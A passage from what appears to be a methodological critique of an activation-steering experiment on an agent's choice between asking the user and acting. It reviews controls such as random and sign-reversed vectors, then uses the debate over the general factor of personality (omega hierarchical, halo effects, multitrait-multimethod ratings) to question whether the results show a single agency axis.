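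One dimension still dominates the results. The first component of the four-column matrix, computed without subtracting averages, accounts for 84% of the summed squared effects (88% with the duplicate column included). But a second component accounts for nearly all of the remaining 16%, so describing the results as a single axis is too strong.

The two groups probably reflect two decisions. In this experiment, the model asks the user a question by calling a tool, so it decides both whether to call a tool at all and whether to call that one or another. Either decision can lead to fewer questions.

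Work on other models suggests that the first decision has its own direction. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) ranked ordinary requests by how likely a model was to open a tool call, then subtracted the average activations of the least likely group from those of the most likely group. The resulting vector raised or lowered the call rate in five models. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model like Yap's, the call rate fell from 0.83 to 0 at a multiplier of −2 and rose to 1 at a multiplier of 2.

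Steering changed the choice of tool far less. When it raised the call rate of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 0.07 to 0.82, factual questions still went to the search engine in every case, and 99% of the calls on arithmetic problems went to the calculator. No tool let the model ask the user a question, so Chen and colleagues didn't test asking against acting. But their results make it plausible that the persistence and risk vectors mainly suppressed tool calls, and that suppressing calls is a different effect from redirecting them.

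### Random vectors of equal size

Yap's experiment had no random-vector control, which matters more because the interventions were large. At multiplier 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times as large as the root-mean-square norm of the activations.

Random vectors change behaviour far less than learned ones in most published comparisons, but their effect varies by model. Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector stopped between 36.7% and 97% of tool calls in customer-service conversations across seven models. Random vectors of the same length stopped at most 8% in six of those models and 17.3% in the seventh, Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller relative of Yap's model. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, though they tested this in just six cells of their matrix.

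Matching vectors by length may not be the right approach, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, depending on how sensitive the later layers are to each direction. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore adjusted the vectors' multipliers until each vector shifted the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They measured the shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

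They applied this to a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B favour true answers over agreeing with the user. The vector raised their preference score by 4.23. None of 320 random directions matched that, but the top 5% raised the score by at least 2.35, more than half as much. A random vector can evidently produce a sizeable shift in an unrelated behaviour.

Luo and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, in which they kept the same contrastive pairs but randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as high. They rebuilt the vector this way 320 times. The 95th percentile of these vectors was 4.12, and four of them exceeded the real one. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with cosines above 0.8, so this control partly compares the vector with itself. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing those cosines alongside the result.

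The two controls would help explain the low rate of asking in Yap's experiment. If plain random vectors also removed most questions, the low rate would be a sign of general disruption. If only the vectors with swapped labels did, the cause would be something besides the trait that varied across the prompts, such as their wording.

### Negative multipliers

A negative multiplier pushes the activations the opposite way along the same direction. It would separate disruption from control because disruption should have much the same effect either way, while a direction that controls a behaviour should reverse it. Let *m*(*α*) be the average number of questions at multiplier *α*. The part of the effect that reverses is

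[*m*(*α*) − *m*(−*α*)] / 2,

and the part that does not is

[*m*(*α*) + *m*(−*α*)] / 2 − *m*(0).

If the risk vector eliminated questions at both 2 and −2, the part of its effect that reverses with the vector would be zero, and the part that doesn't would be −1.04, a loss of the entire baseline. For comparison, Luo and colleagues found that reversing their vector changed its effect from 4.23 to −3.90. The part that reverses is 4.07 and the part that doesn't is 0.17, so nearly all of the effect depended on the vector's sign.

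The same test would help explain the deference result. If the reversed vector made the model ask more, the original would control whether the model asks or acts, but its label would be misleading. If the reversed vector also made the model ask less, both versions would only be disrupting the model's habit of asking.

Reversing the steering direction can also help explain side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which tested steering methods on two Gemma models, found that weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't aimed at. Reversing the direction removed or reversed those gains, which suggests that they came from related concepts in the vector rather than from any weak disturbance to the model. Yap's off-diagonal effects could be checked the same way, preferably at low multipliers, since *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that side effects generally grew with the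 intended effect.

### Mean-difference vectors

One limitation Yap lists is the lack of a comparison with mean-difference vectors, which are computed from average activations without a probe. If five mean-difference vectors gave the same two groups of rows, the pattern would be less likely to be an artifact of the extraction method.

The method used to build a steering vector can change its side effects, and Yap's argument for one axis relies on a matrix of side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of such effects, compared two ways of building a vector against hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, one based on mean differences and one on principal components. When the vectors targeted claims that conflict with outside facts, the component-based one also reduced a second type of hallucination, while the mean-difference one made it worse.

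*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) relates how reliably a mean-difference vector steers to agreement among the individual pairs. If the pairs' differences point in conflicting directions, they cancel and leave a short average vector. Yap could have checked the deference pairs for agreement before steering. The size of the separation between high and low examples seems less informative. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), it had no meaningful relation to steering performance across 50 behaviours, which is consistent with the failure of the accurate risk probe.

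### Scores that exclude broken runs

Yap uses the share of runs without a tool call as a rough measure of whether the model is still coherent. But 38% of unsteered runs also made no tool call, and presumably many of those were sensible text replies, which count the same as collapsed output on this measure.

Ong and colleagues set a limit on broken text in advance. For each vector, they kept only strengths at which every sampled output avoided too much repetition and remained fairly predictable to the unsteered model (perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is, could rise by at most 20%). They then fitted the trend in each score across five strengths inside that range. The matrix instead compares all five of Yap's vectors at multiplier 2, regardless of the model's state.

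Malformed tool calls are another possible source of error. Chen and colleagues found that strong steering made two of their models call tools under invalid names. Yap mentions a "formatting instability" between multipliers 2 and 3 of the tool-use vector, where the share of runs without a tool call first rose and then fell. If the scoring program missed malformed calls, some of the runs it counted as having no tool call may have been failed attempts to act, and reading the transcripts would settle whether they were.

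The same steering vector can look effective or useless depending on how researchers code the answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random ones under several codings of the same choices. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original coding and about zero when the coding was reversed. Yap scores each trait in only one way, so the cross-trait matrix can't show whether its results depend on the coding in this way.

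### The case for a real decision between asking and acting

The best reply to these objections is that other tool calls increased. Steering with the autonomy vector at multiplier 2 removed 46 questions over the 50 scenarios but added 90 other calls. The tool-use vector removed 35 and added 59, and the deference vector removed 33 and added 46. If steering had only removed questions, it would have added no other calls, and if it had replaced each question with one other call, it would have added fewer than it did. The overlap between scores cannot explain the increase, because the count of other calls excludes questions. These three vectors made the model more active as well as less inclined to ask.

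The near-orthogonal vectors could also all feed into one later decision, which would support Yap's interpretation. But different vectors often have similar effects for reasons that wouldn't support it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that some changes to the activations barely affect the output. In their linear approximation, steering by *v* changes the output by *Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes at the steered layer. Adding any *v*₀ with *Jv*₀ = 0 to *v* leaves the result unchanged, so vectors with very different directions can have the same effect.

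In experiments on two models, Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for five traits by two methods. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. This is weaker evidence than it seems that different vectors can have the same effect, because two vectors that barely change the text would also produce similar texts. It is hard to see how else two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 would have the same effect on sentiment. Still, it is mathematically possible for different vectors to have the same effect, so convergence from different directions doesn't by itself identify a decision about agency.

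The large matrix from Ong and colleagues is probably the most useful comparison, since it has many of the controls that Yap's lacks. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects in all three models. On unsteered text, the first component of the same 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the scoring alone did not produce the pattern. The similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the side effects, so five nearly orthogonal vectors could quite plausibly share one main effect in Yap's model.

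But the shared pattern in those three models ran from terse to elaborate answers. Vectors at the elaborate end increased initiative, examples and step-by-step support, and reduced minimal answers. Response length did not fully explain the pattern, which remained dominant after a correction for length. Yap's autonomy vector may have similarly made the model do more of everything. The rise in questions at multiplier 1, though not significant, would fit that explanation.

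## The general factor in human personality data

Yap compared the agency axis to the general factor of personality, which psychologists have debated since 2007 with far more data than anyone has on language models. The debate is about differences between people, but it is useful here because critics of the general factor have worked out in some detail when a large first component is meaningful.

### Five traits and two broader factors

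Most personality research uses five broad traits, called the Big Five. *The Assessment and Heritability of a Brief Measure of Agency* (Junkins, Briley and Derringer, 2025) describes extraverted people as sociable and energetic, agreeable people as compliant and trusting, and conscientious people as organised and responsible. Neurotic people are anxious and emotionally volatile, and people high in openness are curious and imaginative. Psychologists often reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability, so that a high score is desirable on all five traits.

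Researchers designed many Big Five questionnaires to keep the traits independent, but the scores correlate anyway. In 1997 the psychologist John Digman analysed these correlations in 14 sets of data covering 4,496 people, including five sets of teachers' ratings of their students. Digman found two broader factors, alpha and beta. De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2018), in *Take 2 personality factors*, give the average loadings:

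| Trait | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Emotional stability | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Extraversion | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Openness (Digman's "intellect") | 0.07 | 0.57 |

Digman interpreted alpha as the result of socialisation and beta as personal growth. Later researchers renamed them stability and plasticity.

In 2007, Musek proposed a single factor above all five traits, the "Big One". The evidence was the size of the first principal component in data from three questionnaires. That component explained 50%, 42% and 45% of the variance, according to *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality*, a 2010 conference talk by Revelle and Wilt that preceded their 2013 paper on the subject. If all five traits correlated equally, these shares would correspond to correlations of only about 0.28 to 0.38.

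*The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010), an early meta-analysis, combined the Big Five correlations from 212 samples with 144,117 participants and found support for both of Digman's factors and for a general factor above them. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (Musek, 2017) later analysed the same correlations and found that the first principal component accounted for 69% of the variance explained by the first two components together. With so many participants, sampling error can't explain the correlations. Critics generally accept that the traits correlate but dispute what the general factor is.

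### The case for social effectiveness

The leading interpretation of the general factor as a real trait is that it reflects social effectiveness. On this view, people with high scores want to behave in ways that others approve of and are good at doing so, which makes them more agreeable, reliable, calm and outgoing. The rival view is that much of the factor comes from how people fill in questionnaires, such as a habit of describing themselves favourably.

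Some of the best evidence for social effectiveness comes from studies of work. The 2010 meta-analysis included a separate study that related the general factor to supervisors' ratings of job performance. In *The general factor of personality and job performance*, Pelt, van der Linden and colleagues (2017) used earlier meta-analyses to estimate the correlation between the general factor and performance at 0.34, higher than for any single Big Five trait. Controlling for social desirability made no difference. In *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017) also cite studies that link the factor to how many new customers salespeople attract and how often people are arrested. They argue that faked answers are unlikely to predict arrests.

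This is a good argument against faking as the whole explanation. It is a much weaker argument for a single cause, because a total score can predict an outcome better than any of its parts even if the parts have nothing in common. Suppose five uncorrelated traits each correlate at 0.15 with job performance. Their sum then correlates at 0.15 × √5, or 0.34, and none of the traits predicts anything further once the sum is known. This example illustrates the principle but doesn't model Pelt and colleagues' data, because they estimated a factor from correlated traits instead of adding up scores.

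The evidence from emotional intelligence is mixed. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues combined 142 data sources with 36,268 participants and found that the general factor correlated at 0.85 with trait emotional intelligence, which is self-reported, but only at 0.28 with ability emotional intelligence. In ability tests, people solve problems instead of describing themselves, so these tests have less in common with a personality questionnaire. The 0.28 correlation is therefore better evidence that high scorers actually handle emotions well, but it amounts to only about 8% of the variance. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the general factor and trait emotional intelligence may be the same thing. The 0.85 correlation makes this plausible but leaves open what they both measure.

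Twin studies provide a third kind of evidence. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait, genes probably contribute to it. Musek's *Dimensional Structure of Personality and Beyond* (2017) cites several studies that found the general factor to be heritable. However, the sum of heritable traits is heritable even if the traits are unrelated. If five traits were each 45% heritable, through entirely separate genes and environments, their sum would also be 45% heritable. To support a real general factor, researchers would need to show that the same genes influence all five traits, and even then those genes might affect how people describe themselves rather than the traits.

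Some recent papers continue to treat the general factor as real. *Beyond metacognition* (2024) interprets it as a group of traits that help people adapt to their social environment. It cites a correlation of 0.93 with ego-resiliency, the capacity to adjust to changing circumstances, as well as links with leadership and salary. *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality* (2025) follows twins from adolescence into young adulthood and connects the factor to research on a similar general factor in mental disorders. In contrast, *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor* (2020) attributes such a factor to the wording of questions.

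### Agency and communion

Even if the general factor of personality is real, it measures how desirable a person's traits are, not their agency. People who score high on it are open, conscientious, outgoing, friendly and calm.

Psychologists usually treat agency as one of two broad dimensions, the other being communion, following a distinction David Bakan made in 1966. Agency is about individual striving and standing apart from others, while communion is about belonging and common interest. A popular shorthand for the two is "getting ahead" and "getting along". Digman's beta factor resembles agency, and his alpha factor resembles communion.

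De Raad and colleagues looked for these two dimensions in eleven large catalogues of trait words from different languages, with ratings from 7,104 people. Two factors were easy to identify in the separate catalogues, and an analysis of the combined data clearly supported them. One ran from dynamic and enterprising to timid and withdrawn, and the other from kind and helpful to egoistic and domineering. Their relation to the Big Five varied somewhat between catalogues, so their exact boundaries are uncertain.

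Junkins and colleagues measured agency directly. They used a large American survey in which people rated how well adjectives described them, with agency meaning self-focused dominance and assertiveness. Among 5,194 participants who were not twins, agency had these correlations with the Big Five:

| Trait | Correlation with agency |
|---|---|
| Openness | 0.52 |
| Extraversion | 0.51 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
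| Agreeableness | 0.10 |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 |

Extraversion and openness, the two traits that define Digman's beta, are the only ones strongly related to agency. The weak positive correlation between agreeableness and agency is misleading because agreeable people in the survey also tended to be extraverted. When Junkins and colleagues compared people with similar scores on the other four traits, the more agreeable ones reported less agency (a regression coefficient of −0.30). The Big Five accounted for 41% of the variance in agency, and 46% in a separate sample of twins. Part of the remainder is measurement error, since the scale was very short.

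Agency was 44% heritable among the twins, and the genes that influenced the Big Five accounted for 85% of this genetic variance. The argument from heritability depends on shared genetic influence of this kind, not just on the heritability of a score. However, most of the overlap was with extraversion and openness rather than spread across all five traits.

Musek's own data suggest the same thing. *Dimensional Structure of Personality and Beyond* analyses 32 measures of personality, well-being, coping and self-image from 4,963 people in a later wave of the same survey. A single factor explained 30% of the variance, and agency loaded on it at 0.45. The highest loadings were for self-acceptance (0.86), a sense of mastery over one's surroundings (0.83) and self-esteem (0.82). When Musek extracted three factors instead, the first was almost identical to the single general factor (a correlation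 of 0.98), but agency's loading on it fell to 0.07. Agency loaded mainly on the second factor (0.72), along with openness (0.71) and extraversion (0.46).

So Yap's comparison with Musek's factor is probably at the wrong level. The closest human counterpart to an axis from deferring to acting is the agency dimension, which coexists with communion and is partly opposed to agreeableness. The match is imperfect, because an assertive person may also ask a lot of questions.

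The social-effectiveness interpretation combines agency and communion. *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP* (2017) describes people high on the general factor as more often getting along or getting ahead. These are different achievements, and the data from Junkins and colleagues suggest that many people manage only one. A general factor for AI agents could also combine two dimensions, for instance if good agents both followed instructions closely and worked without supervision. The factor would then be closer to a measure of quality than of agency.

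### Omega hierarchical

Revelle and Wilt's main objection is that the size of the first component doesn't measure the strength of a general factor. They recommend omega hierarchical, written ω_h, which is the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from the general factor. If *c*ᵢ is the loading of item *i* on the general factor and *V* is the variance of the total score, then

ω_h = (Σ*c*ᵢ)² / *V*.

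Suppose a questionnaire has six items, three about being talkative and three about being tidy, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the total score is the sum of all the item variances and covariances. If the average correlation between items is 0.30, that sum is 6 + 30 × 0.30 = 15.

Suppose instead that the items correlate at 0.45 within each group of three, and at 0.20 between talkative and tidy items. Only a general factor can account for the 0.20, since the two groups share nothing else. The product of two items' general loadings must equal this correlation, so if all six loadings are equal, each is √0.20, or 0.447. They sum to 2.68, which squared gives 7.2, the variance in total scores due to the general factor. The total variance is 15, so ω_h is 7.2/15, or 0.48. A little under half of the variance in total scores is therefore general, and the rest comes from talkativeness, tidiness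 and the individual items.

Revelle and Wilt compare four such sets of items. All four have an average correlation of 0.30, and the values of ω_h below follow from the formula (theirs differ by at most 0.01):

| Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | Share of the first component | ω_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 42% | 0.72 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 42% | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 42% | 0.24 |
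| 0.75 | 0 | 42% | 0 |

The first component is the same size in every row. In the last row, talkative people are no more or less tidy than anyone else, and there is no general factor. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a questionnaire's reliability, is also 0.72 in all four rows. Musek's original evidence, first-component shares between 42% and 50%, is therefore consistent with both a strong general factor and none.

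### Personality compared with ability tests

Supporters of the general factor of personality often compare it to *g*, the general factor in ability tests. Revelle and Wilt compared eight sets of personality data that supporters had used with five sets of ability tests. The first component explained a similar share of the variance in both, averaging 42% for personality and 44% for ability. But ω_h, the share of variance in the total score that a general factor accounts for, averaged 0.38 for personality and 0.73 for ability.

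A percentage of explained variance can mislead when its denominator is unclear. One study of 628,640 people who answered an online questionnaire reported that the general factor explained 57% of the variance in stability and plasticity, the two factors directly below it, but only 15% of the variance in the trait scores themselves. In another case, researchers reported that a general factor explained 36% of the variance in three broad factors from a temperament survey. That general factor was essentially the same as one of the three, emotional health, on which it loaded at 0.99, compared with 0.18 and 0.24 on the others.

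Another problem is that researchers cannot observe a factor directly and must estimate people's positions on it. In the personality data, the best estimates captured on average 40% of the factor's variance, compared with 75% for ability. At 40%, two factors that correlate at −0.20 could fit the estimates equally well. Revelle and Wilt conclude that any general factor of personality is too poorly determined to be worth discussing.

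Even the modest values of ω_h may be too high, because researchers choose which end of each personality trait counts as high, and that choice can inflate ω_h. Revelle and Wilt simulated 24 items spaced evenly around a circle, with two independent dimensions and no general factor. Items close together correlated positively and items on opposite sides correlated negatively. Reversing the scoring of twelve neighbouring items moved them to the opposite side and raised ω_h from 0 to 0.72. Researchers who score AI agents make a similar choice when, for example, they count deference as low agency.

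Musek replied to the charge of weakness by calculating ω_h for 21 sets of Big Five data. With three factors between the five traits and the general factor, ω_h averaged 0.57 and exceeded 0.50 in 17 sets. With two, it averaged 0.41 and exceeded 0.50 in only four, and in one set it fell from 0.40 to 0.07. The two estimates for the large 2010 meta-analysis were fairly close, at 0.52 and 0.47. Musek emphasises the results with three factors, the default in the software, but Revelle and Wilt point out that five scores provide too few correlations to determine a model with three. A model with two also requires an extra assumption. In one of their examples, ω_h was 0.09, 0.36 or 0.41 depending on that assumption, and the model fitted the data equally well each time.

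Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues defend the general factor of personality more broadly. They argue that comparing it with *g* is unfair because *g* is one of the strongest factors in social science, and that the designers of Big Five questionnaires chose items to keep the traits apart. They also report that general factors from different personality questionnaires correlate with each other at about 0.60 on average. This is probably their best reply to the statistical critique, because a factor that came only from the quirks of one questionnaire wouldn't reappear in another. However, the correlation could still come from habits of answering that people bring to every questionnaire.

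### Overlapping elements

Even if every methodological problem were solved and the traits still correlated positively, they might not share a common cause. Research on intelligence offers at least two other explanations.

In Thomson's model, which Shalizi simulated, each score is the sum of many small elements. Assume that the elements are independent and vary equally. If one score adds up *n*₁ elements, another adds up *n*₂, and they have *n*₁₂ elements in common, their correlation is

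*r* = *n*₁₂ / √(*n*₁*n*₂).

If two scores each draw on 100 elements and share 30 of them, they correlate at 0.30. If the scores draw random fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of a large pool of elements, their expected correlation is √*p*₁ × √*p*₂. A model with one general factor also makes each correlation the product of two loadings, which here would be √*p*₁ and √*p*₂. The two models predict the same correlations, so no analysis of the correlations can distinguish them. Five traits that each used a random 30% of the pool would all correlate at about 0.30, and their first component would explain 44% of the variance, close to what Musek found.

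Personality questionnaires contain examples of this overlap. Enthusiasm, for instance, may belong to both extraversion and agreeableness, so enthusiasm alone would raise a person's scores on both. Some critics argue that the general factor would disappear if researchers corrected for such blended characteristics. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues accept that the overlap can be modelled this way, but prefer a general factor because they think it makes better theoretical sense. Since both explanations fit similar data, their preference isn't further evidence for a common cause.

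Revelle returned to the issue in 2024, listing Thomson's model among the plausible alternatives to a hierarchy of factors and calling factors "convenient fictions" for organising correlations. This view of factors goes further than rejecting the general factor of personality, because it also applies to the Big Five.

### Mutualism

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006. In their mutualism model, abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can learn more from books, for example, and reading more then enlarges the vocabulary. Each ability *x*ᵢ grows towards its own limit *K*ᵢ, which depends on the person's genes and environment, and every other ability adds to its growth:

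d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ.

Here *a*ᵢ is the speed of growth and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others. If five abilities have uncorrelated limits that vary equally between people, and every *M*ᵢⱼ is 0.1, solving the five equations gives a correlation of 0.32 between any two abilities and a first component with 46% of the variance. Quite weak help between abilities is therefore enough to produce a first component as large as those in personality data, even though the model contains no general ability.

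Mutualism is easy to imagine for personality. A calm person may find it easier to make friends, and having friends may make a person calmer. Reliable people may get more responsibility at work and become more confident as a result. These examples are hypothetical, and showing that such effects explain the correlations among the Big Five would require following people over time.

The three explanations do make different predictions about interventions. If a common cause drives the traits, changing one trait directly should leave the others unchanged, while changing the cause should change them all. Under mutualism, changing one trait should gradually affect the others. In Thomson's model, changing an element affects only the scores that include it, so which scores change should depend on which elements the intervention alters.

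Experiments of this kind are much easier on a language model than on a person. Mutualism could explain why traits correlate across models, because one habit might make another easier to learn during training. But it poorly explains what happened when Yap steered a model, because the model's weights stayed fixed and one trait had no time to help another grow.

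## Halo effects, social desirability and shared method in human ratings

Mutualism and Thomson's overlapping elements are explanations of why traits correlate. But most personality studies analyse ratings, and ratings can correlate even if the traits don't. In *Dimensional Structure of Personality and Beyond*, for example, the general factor behind Musek's 32 measures looks strong, with an ω_h of 0.64 or 0.73 depending on how many factors the model places below it. But all 32 scores came from people describing themselves, so anyone with a generally favourable self-image would have scored well on almost everything, whatever their actual traits.

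### The halo effect

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings correlated more highly and more evenly than seemed plausible for such different qualities. Thorndike concluded that officers formed an overall impression of a man as good or bad and let it influence each judgement. Psychologists now call this the halo effect.

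A correlation between one officer's ratings of soldiers' intelligence and leadership can't prove a halo effect, because intelligence may really help a soldier lead. Researchers need to know how much the ratings depend on who gives them. In two recent sets of supervisors' ratings, covering 392 and 342 employees, rater effects accounted for more than 49% of the variance. A general effect accounted for more than 27%, so the supervisors weren't only recording their own biases.

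Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) treat every judgement of a person as a mixture of substance and evaluation. The evaluative part depends on how flattering the item is and how the rater feels about the person. A simple version of this idea, for a rating *y*ᵢ of trait *i*, is

*y*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ*a* + *e*ᵢ.

Here *s*ᵢ is the person's actual level of trait *i*, *t*ᵢ is the tone of the item (positive for praise, negative for criticism and zero if neutral), *a* is the rater's attitude to the person, and *e*ᵢ is random error. If attitudes are unrelated to the actual traits, they add *t*ᵢ*t*ⱼVar(*a*) to the covariance between the ratings of traits *i* and *j*. When high scores are desirable on every trait, this term is positive for every pair. Apart from the constant Var(*a*), it is the product of one number for each trait, which is the pattern a general factor produces. The raters' attitudes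 alone could therefore create a general factor among unrelated traits.

A longer questionnaire would not solve the problem, because random errors tend to cancel out over more items but the rater's attitude stays the same throughout. Repeating the questionnaire later doesn't help much either, because attitudes last. *What personality scales measure* (McCrae and Mõttus, 2019) cites a six-year study of three broad traits in which self-ratings and spouses' ratings each correlated at about 0.80 with the same rater's earlier ratings, but at only about 0.55 with each other. The paper attributes the difference, about 25% of the variance, to stable biases of the individual rater.

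### Two traits and two raters

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect such biases in 1959. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix contains the correlations between at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. In personality research the methods are often different raters. Suppose that a group of people rate how calm and how organised they are, and a friend of each person does the same. The correlations, invented for this example, might be:

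| | Calm (self) | Organised (self) | Calm (friend) | Organised (friend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (self) | 1 | | | |
| Organised (self) | 0.45 | 1 | | |
| Calm (friend) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 | |
| Organised (friend) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 |

People's ratings of themselves agree fairly well with a friend's ratings of them, with a correlation of 0.50 for each trait. Within either rater's answers, ratings of "calm" and "organised" correlate at 0.45, so a researcher with only one rater would probably infer that the two traits are closely related. But people who call themselves calm are only slightly more likely to have a friend who calls them organised (a correlation of 0.10). Most of the 0.45 must therefore be method variance, which is variation that comes from the measuring procedure and is shared by all measures that use it.

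The true correlation between the traits is higher than 0.10, because the raters partly disagree about each trait and their disagreement lowers every correlation between the traits. If the view that both raters share makes up 0.50 of the variance in each rating, the correlation between the traits is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. That is still less than half the correlation in either rater's own answers.

Yap's steering experiment measured five traits with one method, since all five scores came from records of the same runs. Another count from those records wouldn't provide an independent measure. A better design would measure each trait in two separate sets of tasks and check whether, for instance, persistence in one set correlates with risk-taking in the other.

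### What is left when raters have to agree

*The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings* (Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, 2009) combined Thorndike's halo with Digman's alpha and beta factors in one model. In this model, agreeableness and conscientiousness can correlate through halo or through alpha, which they share, while agreeableness and extraversion belong to different factors and can correlate only through halo. In four multitrait-multimethod analyses, different raters agreed moderately about a person's alpha and beta, but the halo factor was mostly unique to each rater.

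This is strong evidence against interpreting the halo factor as a trait, and the factor's other correlations also count against it. *The Evaluative Factor in Self-Ratings of Personality Disorder* (2022) reports that people with high halo scores also tend to overrate their own attractiveness and intelligence. The score predicts how happy people say they are, but not how happy others think they are.

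Researchers agree less about alpha and beta. Beta, which combines extraversion and openness, is the broad factor closest to agency. In 2004, Jeremy Biesanz and Stephen West looked for beta across several raters and did not find it. Colin DeYoung found it in 2006, but its strength depended on the questionnaire. Schimmack (2020), in *No Evidence for A Higher-Oder Plasticity Factor*, calculates from DeYoung's results that the parts of extraversion and openness on which raters agreed correlated at 0.24 in one questionnaire and 0.09 in the other.

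Schimmack then analysed 15 narrower traits in a large online sample, seven related to extraversion and eight to openness, and found a correlation near zero between the two broad traits. A reader who applied a different factor analysis to the same correlations got 0.27. Both methods are defensible, so the size of beta is uncertain even when the data are not in dispute. (Schimmack, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, now says that its model included beta mainly because a reviewer insisted.)

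The general factor has less support than beta. DeYoung, a leading proponent of the two broad factors, alpha and beta, concluded in 2015 that they correlate in one person's ratings because of rater bias, and that no general factor exists above them. Chang, Connelly and Geeza (2012), in *Separating Method Factors and Higher Order Traits of the Big Five*, combined earlier studies that used several raters and found only weak support for a general factor.

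A 2013 meta-analysis combined self-ratings and peer ratings from 56 samples totalling 11,941 people. After correction for measurement error, correlations between self-ratings and peer ratings of the same trait ranged from 0.43 for neuroticism to 0.59 for extraversion, similar to the example above. Most correlations between one rater's score on one trait and the other rater's score on a different trait were below 0.15.

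Once the model separated traits from rater effects, the average absolute correlation between the five traits was only 0.12. If every correlation were 0.12, the first principal component would explain 30% of the variance, compared with 20% for unrelated traits and the 42% to 50% that Musek reported from questionnaires. Loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.17 for agreeableness to 0.40 for emotional stability, so the factor explained between 3% and 16% of the variance in each trait. Its ω_h, calculated here as a share of the variance that all the factors explained, was 0.21, below the 0.50 that a common rule of thumb sets as the minimum for interpreting a general factor.

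### How long the raters have known each other

Comparing ratings from different people removes only the biases they don't share. Suppose people can see how sociable a new colleague is, and assume that sociable people are also imaginative. Their ratings of new colleagues' imagination will then correlate with those colleagues' ratings of their own sociability, even if the raters have seen no sign of imagination. The two sets of ratings would appear to confirm a link between the traits, but the correlation would come from the raters' assumption.

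If the general factor is real, it should be at least as clear among people who know each other well, because their ratings are more accurate. If it comes from assumptions, it should fade as people learn more about each other. The 2013 meta-analysis tested this:

| | Known for a median of 6 months | Known for a median of about 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between alpha and beta | 0.57 | 0.24 |
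| ω_h of the general factor | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Self-ratings and peer ratings of each trait agreed more in the long-acquainted group, but the general factor was much weaker. The remaining factor was mostly emotional stability and explained no more than 3% of the variance in any other trait. For people who had known each other for 20 years, the estimated correlation between alpha and beta was 0.11, which could easily be zero, and the estimated ω_h was 0.08.

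These studies compare different pairs of people, so other differences between the groups may contribute. For example, pairs who have known each other for a long time include many married couples. Still, it is hard to see why a real general factor would be clearest to the raters who know a person least.

Beta did not fade in the same way. Extraversion and openness remained correlated in the long-acquainted group and in both North American and European samples. Alpha was absent from the European samples, where agreeableness was almost unrelated to conscientiousness and neuroticism, although few European studies were available. Beta's persistence gives some support to the idea that people differ in something like agency, but a factor with only two traits is little more than the correlation between them.

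Not every general factor does so poorly across raters. Psychologists also study a general factor of psychopathology, a tendency to have many kinds of mental health problem at once. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor of psychopathology* (2025) cites a widely used checklist for children on which the total problem scores from children, parents and teachers correlate at 0.54 on average. This agreement shows that the total reflects more than rater bias, but it isn't evidence of a common factor. If self-ratings and a friend's ratings correlated at 0.50 on each of five unrelated traits, with no halo in either, the totals would also correlate at 0.50. Evidence for a common factor has to come from correlations between one rater's scores on one trait and another rater's scores on a different trait.

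### Rewriting the items

Researchers can also use the halo formula to test for social desirability without a second rater, by rewriting the items so that neither answer is flattering. For example, "I get things done" might become "I prefer to finish one task before starting another". The tone *t*ᵢ then falls towards zero, and any correlations that come from social desirability should disappear.

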